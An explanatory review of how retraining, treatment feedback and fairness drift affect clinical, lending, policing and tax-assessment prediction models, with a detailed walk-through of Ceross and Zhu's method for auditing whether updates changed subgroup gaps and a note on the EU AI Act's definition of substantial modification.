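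Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, depending on the analysis, and retraining on the random subset did just as well. Retraining on the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, and not retraining gave 0.59 to 0.62. Since the subset was no larger than a typical batch, the latest batch probably did worse because its data came from fewer patients and a single period. Even the best of these models was weak, since random guessing would score 0.5.

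Bilionis and colleagues write that latest-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their own figures support this only in part.

| Groups compared by | True positive rate gap: latest batch | True positive rate gap: all data | Share flagged gap: latest batch | Share flagged gap: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 13 points | 16 points | 16 points | 18 points |
| Age | 17 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
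| Caregiver's education | 20 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Household income | 19 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The latest batch gave a larger gap in true positive rates for age, education and income, but a smaller one for sex. The income gap in the share of patients flagged was the same either way. Many of these differences may be due to chance, because a tenth of one dataset is only 10 to 18 patients and an average batch has 17 to 30. Even a fair model would show sizeable gaps in groups that small, and chance differences don't cancel out because the study averages gaps without regard to their direction.

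Between successive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. Models with nearly equal accuracy, all trained on the full past data, disagreed on about 20% to 32% of cases, although in some tests they all made the same predictions. This disagreement generally fell as data accumulated. Successive versions can share most of their training data, as in the last full retraining, where four of the five batches were the same as before. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that the data support only one prediction for each patient, and many more predictions might flip if a developer also changed the algorithm.

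The researchers counted patients as unstable if more than 20% of the predictions for them flipped. They also let the model abstain, leaving the decision to a clinician, when a case was unlike anything in the training data. The model abstained on the cases with the greatest average distance to their nearest training cases, up to about 5% of the total.

| Patients | Unstable predictions | Model abstained in over 10% of weeks |
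|---|---|---|
| Older / younger | 4.2% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 7.9% |
| Female / male | 5.2% / 4.2% | 6.8% / 5.9% |
| Lower / higher income | 5.4% / 3.6% | 8.4% / 5.3% |
| Lower / higher caregiver education | 5.1% / 4.4% | 8.0% / 5.5% |

Predictions were less stable for older children, girls and children from poorer or less educated households. The differences were small. If half the patients were girls, the one-point difference between the sexes amounts to two or three children.

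A second measure used the chance that two models trained on resampled data would agree about a patient, and counted the patient as unstable if that chance ever fell below 75%. The paper's text gives an average of 31.9% of patients unstable, but the group figures range only from 9% to 17%, so the average and the group figures must come from different calculations.

Abstaining generally improved performance and stability on the remaining cases, but not for every group. In one dataset, where patients were grouped by income, accuracy improved a little and the gaps between groups shrank. In another, grouped by age, accuracy hardly changed, the gap in true positive rates grew and the gap in the share flagged shrank. The model abstained more often on children from poorer and less educated households, who then got less help from it. According to the paper's text, it also abstained more on boys, but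 the table shows more abstention on girls. An auditor should count abstentions by group, because error rates calculated without the abstained cases leave these patients out.

### When treatment changes the training data

The diabetes study replayed old records, so nobody had acted on the model's predictions. In a working hospital, as in the earlier example of kidney injury, treating flagged patients improves their outcomes, so the next version of the model learns a lower risk for similar patients. If the hospital keeps retraining the model, it may repeatedly stop and restart treatment for such patients.

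Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients would die without treatment and 20 would die with it. A hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 30% and retrains its model each year on the latest year's outcomes.

| Year | Predicted risk | Treated? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

Each version of the model describes the previous year correctly, yet 20 patients die needlessly every second year. Full retraining may only delay these deaths. If the original data covered one year, the second version would estimate 30% and the third 27%, and the hospital would stop treating in year three.

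Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that such swings can continue indefinitely when treatment responds strongly to the score. With a weaker response, the score settles at a value that matches the risk after doctors have acted on it. For example, suppose a patient's risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it. If doctors treated each patient with a probability equal to the score, this patient's score would settle at 33%. That matches neither risk, so the score, though stable, wouldn't tell a doctor what treatment could achieve.

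Feedback can also reinforce a prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for certain patients who have had stem-cell transplants. They don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital never collects the data that would show it.

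Routine accuracy checks may miss this harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can worsen outcomes for a group of patients and still rank patients well. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated before and after deployment, deploying it did not change outcomes. An auditor who finds that a model is still well calibrated after a hospital adopts it should therefore ask whether staff acted on its predictions.

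### How much damage one retraining can do

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this kind of feedback with records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They divided the data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated using it in the next. In the later period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the model's warnings, and then retrained the model on the altered records.

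*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) reports that specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining. After each update, the threshold was set so that the model still caught 90% of deaths.

These are relative losses. In the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a drop of 17 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. The model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

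The first retraining was unusually bad. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 0.41 when half of them did. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, so that up to 1% of those it had correctly rated safe would die. Such deaths are hard for any model to predict, and catching 90% of them requires a lower threshold, which causes many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also did damage when there was little or no neglect, but the headline loss probably isn't due to successful treatment alone. The results show that feedback can be serious, but not how large it is in a particular hospital, where nobody knows in advance how often staff will follow the warnings or how well the treatment will work.

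Feedback can degrade a model even if its own predictions have never guided treatment. In the same research, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had previously used a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's predictions could make the other's out of date, and each lost 1% to 28% of its effective accuracy. An auditor therefore needs a list of the other models used on the same patients.

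### Loans and patrols

Lenders face a different kind of feedback, because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% with a certain characteristic. The lender sees those applicants repay and never learns that the other 90% would have too. Retraining therefore increases the weight the model gives to that characteristic, even though it makes no difference to repayment.

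In this example, retraining moves the model as far from the correct one as its settings allow, even though the lender's decisions don't change anyone's behaviour. This shows that a low default rate among accepted borrowers is weak evidence that the lender was right to refuse the others. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens to real lenders.

Other results on feedback are more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that what the model predicts depends at least slightly on something the model can't influence, such as an item's real quality. He proves that, with suitable limits on the model's parameters, repeated retraining then moves towards that stable part, even if the model's influence is much larger. This is reassuring where outcomes exist for everybody, but a lender with no outcomes for refused applicants can't assume that it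 applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple test for feedback through the training data, which is whether a case and its outcome enter the data regardless of the decision. If they do, this kind of feedback doesn't arise.

Police patrols often fail that test. *FairSense* (2025) describes the usual loop, which starts when a model sends more officers to a district because of a short rise in crime or a wrong prediction. The officers discover more crime there, so the model sends them back. Suppose two districts have equal crime but 55 and 45 past records, and the police patrol only the one with more records, where they find 10 crimes a week. After ten weeks the records stand at 155 and 45, so the data appear to justify the patrols.

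The direction of this feedback depends on local data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive models with traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Both methods produced feedback. The predictive models were fairer and more accurate over the period, but their bias grew faster, so they might be worse in a longer simulation.

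In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, whereas a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland showed over-policing of minority and low-income areas. A city therefore can't rely on another city's audit to predict which residents will get the extra patrols. Switching from arrests to victims' reports may not remove the bias. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá in which the model identified too few hotspots in districts where victims reported fewer crimes.

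### Remedies and what they cost

Hospitals can start by recording which predictions staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues tried two ways of using such a record, and neither fully restored specificity. Dropping treated patients from the training data left fewer examples of the outcome, and adding treatment status as an input made the model rely too heavily on it. Without the record, a hospital that wanted to exclude treated patients would have to drop everyone the model had flagged, and the next version would be trained only on patients rated low-risk.

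*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a holdout group to get cleaner data. A random group of patients gets ordinary care without a risk score, and the next version of the model is trained only on their data. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace this group, because doctors probably had a reason not to treat them.

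One example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the group was about 10,300 by one method and 13,300 by another. About 2.4% of women develop the condition, so the smaller group would include around 250 cases. A minority making up 5% of that group would have about 12 cases, too few for a useful check on bias.

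The women held out don't benefit from the score, so they face a higher risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without them, everybody would eventually get inaccurate scores. That is a reasonable argument about total harm, but the women held out take on that risk for the benefit of later patients. The hospital has to decide whom it can ethically hold out and whether to ask for their consent. A lender could do something similar by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. It would lose money on some of them, and those who defaulted could be worse off than if it had refused them.

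Modelling the treatment avoids withholding anything. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* notes that a model for guiding treatment would ideally learn from untreated patients, but doctors treat people partly because of their risk. Statisticians can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. If 20 of 100 treated patients died and treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk was 40%. If treatment cuts the risk by only a third, the untreated risk was 30%, and that difference could change who gets treated next year. The estimate depends on good treatment records and knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others. Balcarcel and colleagues would prefer data from randomised trials, but the model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

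To reduce unnecessary changes between versions, Bertsimas and colleagues train many candidate models on each successive dataset. They discard any whose error exceeds the best candidate's by more than a set tolerance, such as 5%. From the rest, they choose one model per dataset to minimize the total change across the sequence. They tested the method on hospital records, photographs and news headlines, and used it at a large American hospital to predict patient deaths.

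They report that giving up 2% of predictive power made the models 30% more stable on average. The typical loss may be smaller, because the 2% figure comes from the loosest tolerance and is mostly due to one neural network that lost 15%. Without that network, the average loss would be about 0.7%. The type of model the hospital uses became 25% more stable with almost no loss of predictive power.

But their measure of stability mainly compares the models' structure, such as the weights, rather than counting the decisions that flip. They found that similar models often make similar predictions, although a small change in a weight can flip the decision for someone close to the threshold. In another test, the amounts that explanations attributed to each input changed only about 6% less between versions than with ordinary retraining. An auditor should therefore still count the flipped decisions.

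Limiting how much a model changes doesn't remove feedback either. If treatment has cut the death rate among flagged patients from 40% to 20%, a slowly changing model may take longer to learn the misleading 20% risk, but it will still learn it unless the hospital corrects the data.

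## Measuring whether an update changed bias

Comparing a model's subgroup gap before and after an update can be misleading, because other changes can also affect the gap. Suppose a hospital updates its triage model in January 2025, and the gap in true positive rates between patients who speak the local language and those who don't falls from 10 points in 2024 to 6 points in 2025. The hospital also hired interpreters in 2025, so staff recorded symptoms more fully, and the old version would have had a gap of only 3 points that year. The update therefore left the gap 3 points wider than it would otherwise have been, although the hospital might conclude from the before-and-after comparison that the update cut the gap by 4 points.

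Fairness drift is change over time in the performance gap between subgroups, whether or not the model is updated. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations" and listed tests for it among the field's unsolved problems. Work on it remains scarce. *KAISEN* (2026) notes that most audit studies evaluate a model at a single point in time.

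Overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness drift. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes random forests retrained on data from successive years to predict long-term unemployment. Their fairness metrics changed enough that the paper recommends checking them as well as overall performance, which alone might have suggested that retraining was safe.

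### When the gap moves and the model doesn't

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) reports a clear case outside medicine. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes on their estimated values, which its assessor normally updates every three years. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, if one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to sale price was typically about 27% lower. Owners of cheaper homes therefore paid tax at a higher rate.

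Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. If the assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000, its owner pays too much tax, but if the price later rises to $120,000, the same assessment becomes correct. Rising prices therefore reduced the 27% to about 23% before the county had reassessed any homes there.

The county introduced a new machine learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared each area with areas that did not have the model yet. In Chicago the new model removed about half of the bias against cheap homes. In the southern suburbs it had no detectable effect, partly because the market had already corrected some of the bias. Prices also stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new model's values there were too high.

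An auditor who compared the southern suburbs in 2017 and 2023 would have credited the new model with an improvement that came mostly from the market. The Chicago result is less certain than it sounds because its p-value is 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification, and the estimate combines the effects of several changes, including better data and new rules for adjusting the model's output.

Liu could estimate what would have happened without the model by using the areas that had not yet received it. A hospital that updates its model for everyone at once has no such areas, but it can keep the old version and run it on the new patients.

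### Three surgical models over ten years

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of fairness drift in medicine, used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. About 91% of the patients were men and 79% were White. The researchers trained three random forest models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. None of the models used race as an input.

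They then tested two copies of each model every quarter. They left one copy unchanged. For the other, they used ADWIN to detect worsening calibration across all patients combined, and a statistical test to choose the mildest adequate correction. This led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. Full retraining was not among the options, so the study can't show how it would have affected the gaps.

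Recalibration applies the same correction to everyone's scores, but it can still change the gap in false positive rates between groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 300 of 1,000 healthy patients in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. Recalibration lowers the scores, and 100 of the wrongly flagged patients in group A and 200 in group B drop below the threshold. That leaves 200 in each group and closes the gap of 10 percentage points. If the model had started with 400 in group A and 300 in group B, and the same numbers had dropped below the threshold, 300 and 100 would have remained and the gap would have doubled to 20 points.

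In the veterans' data, recalibration narrowed some gaps, widened one and left others alone.

| Gap | Without updates | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Accuracy rose in both groups, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to nearly its original size |
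| Death, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Widened | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updates in later years |

For pneumonia, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in the unchanged model, but the calibration gap narrowed because predictions got worse for men and not for women. Recalibration helped men more than women, so the calibration gap ended up wider than it would have been without updates. An auditor who looked only at the calibration gap would conclude that the unchanged model was fairer, although its predictions were worse.

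The accuracy gaps are also hard to interpret because only about 2% of patients got pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model raises a false alarm. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its true positive rate was 18 points lower for women. The accuracy gap therefore widened mainly because false alarms increased more for men. It gives little information about whether the model was missing more women who went on to get pneumonia, which a surgeon might care about more. In the readmission model, recalibration restored overall accuracy but lowered the true positive rate below its original level.

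A gap can also change direction. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, so the gap probably closed and then reopened in favor of White patients.

Davis and colleagues reasonably call their study exploratory. They checked many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual, and they judged some trends partly by eye. In their discussion, they credit recalibration with reducing some of the drift in the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men, but they found no sign of this when they tested for it (p-values of 0.73 to 0.75).

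Even this dataset contains few deaths per group when divided by sex and quarter. It includes about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, fewer than 40 of which ended in death. A true positive rate of 82% measured on so few deaths has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. Patterns over ten years can still be informative, but an auditor judging whether updating changed a gap needs a single estimate with a measure of its uncertainty.

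### Comparing an updated model with the frozen one

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine how far an auditor can trust such an estimate. Their method looks back over a completed series of updates and compares them with the frozen model, the original version kept unchanged:

1. In each reporting period, the auditor collects fresh cases with known outcomes. Nobody may have used these cases to train the model or to decide on any update, including later ones.
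2. Both the updated and the frozen model score every case.
3. The auditor calculates each model's subgroup gap and drops the sign, so a gap counts the same whichever group does better.
4. The auditor subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's gap, then averages the differences over all periods.

For T periods, where g is the gap in percentage points, this gives

D = (1/T) × Σ (|g updated| − |g frozen|)

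A negative D means that updating reduced the gap on average. The auditor calculates D separately for true positive rates and false positive rates. In this made-up example, the first update comes after the first quarter:

| Quarter | Frozen model's gap | Updated model's gap | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | −5 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Average | | | −1 |

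Updating reduced the gap by one point on average, but in the latest quarter the updated model has the wider gap. The average measures the effect of the whole programme of updates, so a hospital deciding whether to keep the current version also needs the latest quarter's result.

Testing both models on the same cases removes the effect of changes in the patients. It usually makes the comparison more precise too, because a batch of unusually hard cases affects both models. But the effect on precision depends on whether both models' gaps favour the same group. In one simulation by Ceross and Zhu, agreement between the two models' predictions cut the variance of the estimate by about half when the gaps favoured the same group, but raised it by about half when they favoured different groups.

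### Why noise makes gaps look bigger

Suppose a model has the same true positive rate in two groups. A small audit might still measure a gap of +3 points one quarter and −3 the next. These gaps average to zero, but their absolute values average to 3 points. Random error therefore makes a small gap look larger than it is when the auditor ignores the sign.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that many common summaries of the differences between groups overstate them. If an auditor measures how much a model's accuracy varies across several groups, the measured variance will on average equal the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results. Small groups have large sampling variances, so a model that treats everyone alike can look badly biased when an auditor divides people into small groups by race, sex and age. In one real dataset,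 the usual measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measures did not.

Subtracting one model's gap from the other's cancels the error only if both gaps are inflated by the same amount, but a gap near zero is inflated much more than a large one. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so updating has widened the gap by 5 points. The table shows what an auditor would find on average for different numbers of people with the relevant outcome in each period's audit.

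| Smaller group | Larger group | Frozen model's gap (truly 0) | Updated model's gap (truly 5) | Estimated change (truly +5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | +0.86 |
| 100 | 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | +1.67 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | +3.05 |

Even with 2,500 relevant cases per period, the average estimate is 3.05 points instead of 5. If the measure is a true positive rate and a tenth of patients need urgent care, the hospital would need outcomes for about 25,000 patients per period to get 2,500 relevant cases.

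Adding more periods doesn't fix this. Over ten periods like the one in the last row, the spread of the estimates is about a third as large as for one period, but they still cluster around 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. Adding more cases to each period does help, but halving the error in the frozen model's gap takes about four times as many cases.

An auditor could instead average the signed gaps and then take the absolute value. In this example, that would cut the inflation of the frozen model's gap over ten periods from 2 points to about 0.6. But gaps in opposite directions would cancel out, so a model that favoured one group by 5 points in spring and the other by 5 points in autumn would appear to have no gap.

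### The decision margin and the four verdicts

An estimate of D becomes a verdict only when the auditor has said how large a change has to be to matter. The decision margin is the smallest change in a measure that the audit will treat as a real increase or reduction. Ceross and Zhu use 0.5 percentage points as an illustration. The auditor calculates a 95% interval for D and compares it with the margin:

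- If the whole interval is below −0.5, updating reduced the gap.
- If the whole interval is above +0.5, updating increased the gap.
- If the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5, any change was too small to matter.
- In all other cases, the audit is inconclusive.

The third and fourth verdicts are easy to confuse. In one simulated audit, the estimated change was 0.05 points, which looks like no change, but the interval ran from −0.63 to +0.87, so the data were compatible with a reduction or an increase larger than the margin. The correct verdict was "inconclusive", and a company that reported "no evidence of increased bias" would mislead its readers.

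The people accountable for the model have to choose the margin by judging how many more missed patients would matter, because statistics can't determine it. If 2,000 patients in the smaller group need urgent care each year, a drop of half a percentage point in their true positive rate means 10 more missed patients a year. Ceross and Zhu want whoever chooses the margin to consult those affected and to set it before anyone sees the results. The margin applies only to the change, so a model with a 20-point gap between groups could still pass with a verdict of no meaningful change.

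### Two thousand audits of the same updates

The verdict also depends on how the auditor calculates the interval. A common method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample from the audit's own cases, with some cases appearing more than once and others not at all, then recalculates D. This is repeated 10,000 times. The percentile interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The basic interval reflects that range around the original estimate, so if the percentile interval extends further above the estimate than below it, the basic interval extends further below by the same amount.

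The choice of interval method can turn an inconclusive audit into a reported reduction in bias. In one simulated audit, the estimated change in the gap was −1.90 points. The percentile interval ran from −3.20 to +1.59, which is inconclusive. Reflecting this interval around the estimate gave a basic interval from −5.40 to −0.60, just far enough below the margin to declare a reduction, although updating had actually widened the gap by 2.12 points. Ceross and Zhu picked this audit because it went wrong, and with five million draws instead of 10,000, the upper end of the basic interval moved almost exactly onto the margin.

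To see how often this happens, they simulated 20 histories of a logistic regression model refitted at fixed intervals over ten periods, while the link between inputs and outcomes changed in a minority group. They audited each history 100 times, with 1,250 new cases per period. The simulation let them calculate the true change in the gap and check every verdict against it. These are the results for true positive rates. The third method is a basic interval built from smaller bootstrap samples.

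| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Wrong share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller samples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from the percentile to the basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts and 14 times as many wrong ones. Of the 43 wrong verdicts, 13 were for reductions and 30 were for increases that had not happened. Both methods used the same data and produced intervals of the same width. The first column, coverage, should be 95% for all three methods.

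The last column matters most to someone reading a published audit. An interval with true 95% coverage limits wrong verdicts to 5% of all audits, including the inconclusive ones. If companies publish only the audits that reached a verdict, the share of published verdicts that are wrong can be much higher. Widening the margin may not lower this share. When Ceross and Zhu raised the margin from 0.1 to 1 point, wrong verdicts with the basic interval fell from 53 to 33, but their share of all verdicts rose from 9.2% to 11.8%.

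Coverage alone also doesn't show whether verdicts are right. In the earlier example with a true increase of 5 points, and 500 and 2,000 relevant cases per period, the percentile interval contained the true change in only 12% of audits. Yet verdicts based on it correctly reported an increase in 58% of audits and were never wrong. An interval from 1.5 to 4.5, for example, understates the size of the change but is still well above the margin, so the verdict is correct.

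The same bias can lead to wrong verdicts when some gaps widen and others narrow. In another simulation, updating created gaps of about 5 points in seven periods and narrowed a large gap by 5 points in the other three, so the true average change was an increase of 2 points. With only 25 relevant cases in the smaller group, noise hid most of the new gaps but less of the narrowing, and the average estimated change was about −0.4 points under a normal approximation. Of 2,000 audits, three wrongly found a reduction using the percentile interval, and 109 did using the basic interval.

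The percentile interval isn't always the right choice. Across 299 combinations of history and updating policy, the basic interval had lower coverage than the percentile interval for true positive rates in 229, but higher coverage in 19. Another method, which combines separate intervals for each rate, guarantees at least 95% coverage if its assumptions hold, but at the smallest audit size it was inconclusive every time the model had changed. Where a false claim of reduced bias would do the most harm, an auditor has good reason to use a cautious method and accept many inconclusive results. The auditor should choose both the method and the measure before seeing the data.

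Larger audits are the safest way to get more verdicts, but they have to be very large. With the percentile interval, the share of audits that reached a correct verdict on true positive rates rose from 4% with 1,250 cases per period to 30% with 5,000 and 57% with 20,000. At that largest size, which totals 200,000 cases over the ten periods, about 43% of the audits were still inconclusive. A single hospital may never have enough cases to tell whether its updates changed a gap by half a point.

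### Whose cases count

An audit's sample often differs from the people the organisation uses the model on. For example, an auditor may include extra cases from a small group, or a survey may reach some households more easily than others. Statisticians correct for this by giving each record a weight equal to the number of people it represents.

Suppose an audit samples 100 people from one group who should not be flagged. Fifty live in rural areas and represent 50 people each, and 50 live in cities and represent 200 each. The frozen model wrongly flags 20% of the sample in both areas, while the updated model wrongly flags 10% in rural areas and 24% in cities. Both models have a false positive rate of 10% in the comparison group. If all 100 records count equally, the update lowers the first group's rate from 20% to 17% and narrows the gap between the groups by 3 points. But when each record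 is weighted by the number of people it represents, the rate rises to 21.2% and the gap widens by 1.2 points.

The same thing happened with real data. Ceross and Zhu used US Census Bureau survey records to predict whether people were employed and at work. They trained a model on 2013 data, tested it on ten later years in 29 states, and compared false positive rates for Black and White respondents. With equal weight for every record, updating at fixed intervals reduced the gap by 0.691 points on average. When they weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represented, updating increased the gap by 0.528 points.

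The weighted figure is usually more relevant to a claim about the effect on a population. But this comparison has no uncertainty intervals, and neither figure is a national estimate, because the researchers capped the number of records from each state and left out states with too few people in either group. The comparison is good evidence that weighting can reverse a conclusion, but not that updating such models makes them less fair.

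Weights also work only if the auditor knows how the cases entered the sample. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when selection has distorted the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor states assumptions about how the selection happened. A lender that knows outcomes only for approved applicants can't correct the distortion by weighting them, because some kinds of applicant may be missing altogether.

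### Narrower gaps with worse results

In the Census example, Black respondents' average false positive rate rose under updating by 0.556 points with equal weights and 1.063 points with population weights. With equal weights, the gap narrowed despite this increase.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for a related problem, in which developers achieve equality by making a model worse for the group it serves best. If a triage model finds 88% of urgent patients in one group and 80% in another, an update that lowers the first figure to 80% removes the gap without helping either group. The paper covers methods that enforce equality deliberately, but an ordinary update can have the same effect by accident. Drift can also cause it without any update, as when the veterans' pneumonia model became less well calibrated for men.

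An update can also widen the gap while improving the rates for both groups. For example, raising the two rates from 88% and 80% to 95% and 84% finds more urgent patients in both groups but widens the gap from 8 to 11 points. The people answerable for the model have to decide whether to accept such an update, and they can't do that from the gap alone, so the audit has to give each group's rates under both models.

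### What the audit report should contain

Ceross and Zhu ask auditors to document five things:

- The target, meaning the measure, the population, the frozen model and the completed series of updates, the periods, and the weights given to people and periods.
- The audit data, including how the auditor sampled cases and obtained outcomes, and how many cases in each group both models flagged, neither flagged, or only one flagged.
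- The uncertainty, with the estimate, the interval, the method behind it, and the reasons for trusting that method with these data.
- The decision, meaning the margin, the reasons for it and the rule for reaching a verdict, with inconclusive as a possible result.
- The outcomes for each group under both models.

These requirements are sensible, and most take little work to meet if the organisation can still run the frozen model. Justifying the interval method is the hardest, because the simulations show that no simple rule identifies a reliable one. An auditor may have to simulate audits with similar group sizes and gaps to find out how often the method leads to a wrong verdict. Nobody has yet tested the checklist in a real deployment.

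The evidence for this method is limited to the 2,000 audits of simulated logistic regressions with two groups, so the error rates may be quite different for other models. The method evaluates a completed series of updates and doesn't predict the effect of the next one. It also assumes that the auditor tests once, at the end of a period fixed beforehand, so testing after every update requires different methods.

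Feedback is a more serious problem for a model that guides treatment, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. If only the updated pneumonia model flags a patient and treatment then keeps the patient well, the updated model is scored as wrong and the frozen one as right. If this happens more often in one group, the comparison will misstate how updating changed the gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu acknowledge that measuring the effects of deployment requires further assumptions.

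## When a changed model is no longer the model that was audited

A lender that retrains its credit model every month can rarely afford a full audit every month, so most of the time it relies on an audit of an earlier version. Its reasoning has three premises:

1. The model passed its audit.
2. The model in use today is the same model.
3. The people it scores today are like the people in the audit.

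If all three premises are true, today's model should pass too. The first can be false because the verdict was wrong, as up to 11% of verdicts were in Ceross and Zhu's simulations. The third can become false even if nobody changes the model, as happened with EuroSCORE when heart surgery became safer. An auditor can check either one with new cases. The second is harder to check because people mean different things by "the same model".

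### Four meanings of "the same model"

Two versions of a model can share a name, parameters, behaviour or purpose, and one of these can change while others stay the same.

| What happens | Name | Parameters | Decisions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank retrains its credit model | Same | Different | Mostly the same | Same |
| An employer lowers the cut-off on a hiring tool | Same | Same | Different | Same |
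| A supplier answers requests for an old model with a new one | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| An employer starts using a hiring tool for promotions | Same | Same | Same for the same inputs | Different |
| An engineer reorders the units in a neural network | Same | Different | Same | Same |

The name is the easiest to check and the least informative. A computer can quickly compare two sets of parameters. If they match, and the cut-off and the software that prepares the inputs are also unchanged, an ordinary credit model will treat the same applicant the same way. But different parameters don't show that anything important has changed. In the last row, the file lists the network's units in a different order, but every decision stays the same.

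Behaviour matters most to the people being scored, but nobody can compare two versions on every possible input. A comparison on a sample can show only that they are close, and small differences can add up over successive updates. If an auditor accepts any update that changes no more than 2% of decisions, as many as 24% could differ from those of the audited version after 12 updates. The auditor therefore has to compare each new version with the audited one as well as with the previous one.

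A change of purpose can invalidate an audit even if the model is unchanged. An audit of a hiring tool tests it on applicants and uses their later job performance as the label. If the employer also uses the tool's scores to choose which employees to promote, that audit provides no error rates for employees.

Whether two versions of a model count as the same also depends on the criterion. If retraining changes individual decisions but leaves every group's error rates the same, the earlier finding on bias is still correct, but a lender's advice to refused applicants may no longer hold. Auditors can't know that the error rates stayed the same without measuring them again. They therefore have little reason to skip a test because two versions seem the same, unless the parameters, the cut-off and everything else that affects the output are unchanged.

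### What the AI Act counts as a new system

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on purpose and on compliance with its requirements. It uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a high-risk system to be assessed again. According to Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change has to meet three conditions:

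- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider, usually the company that developed the system, did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

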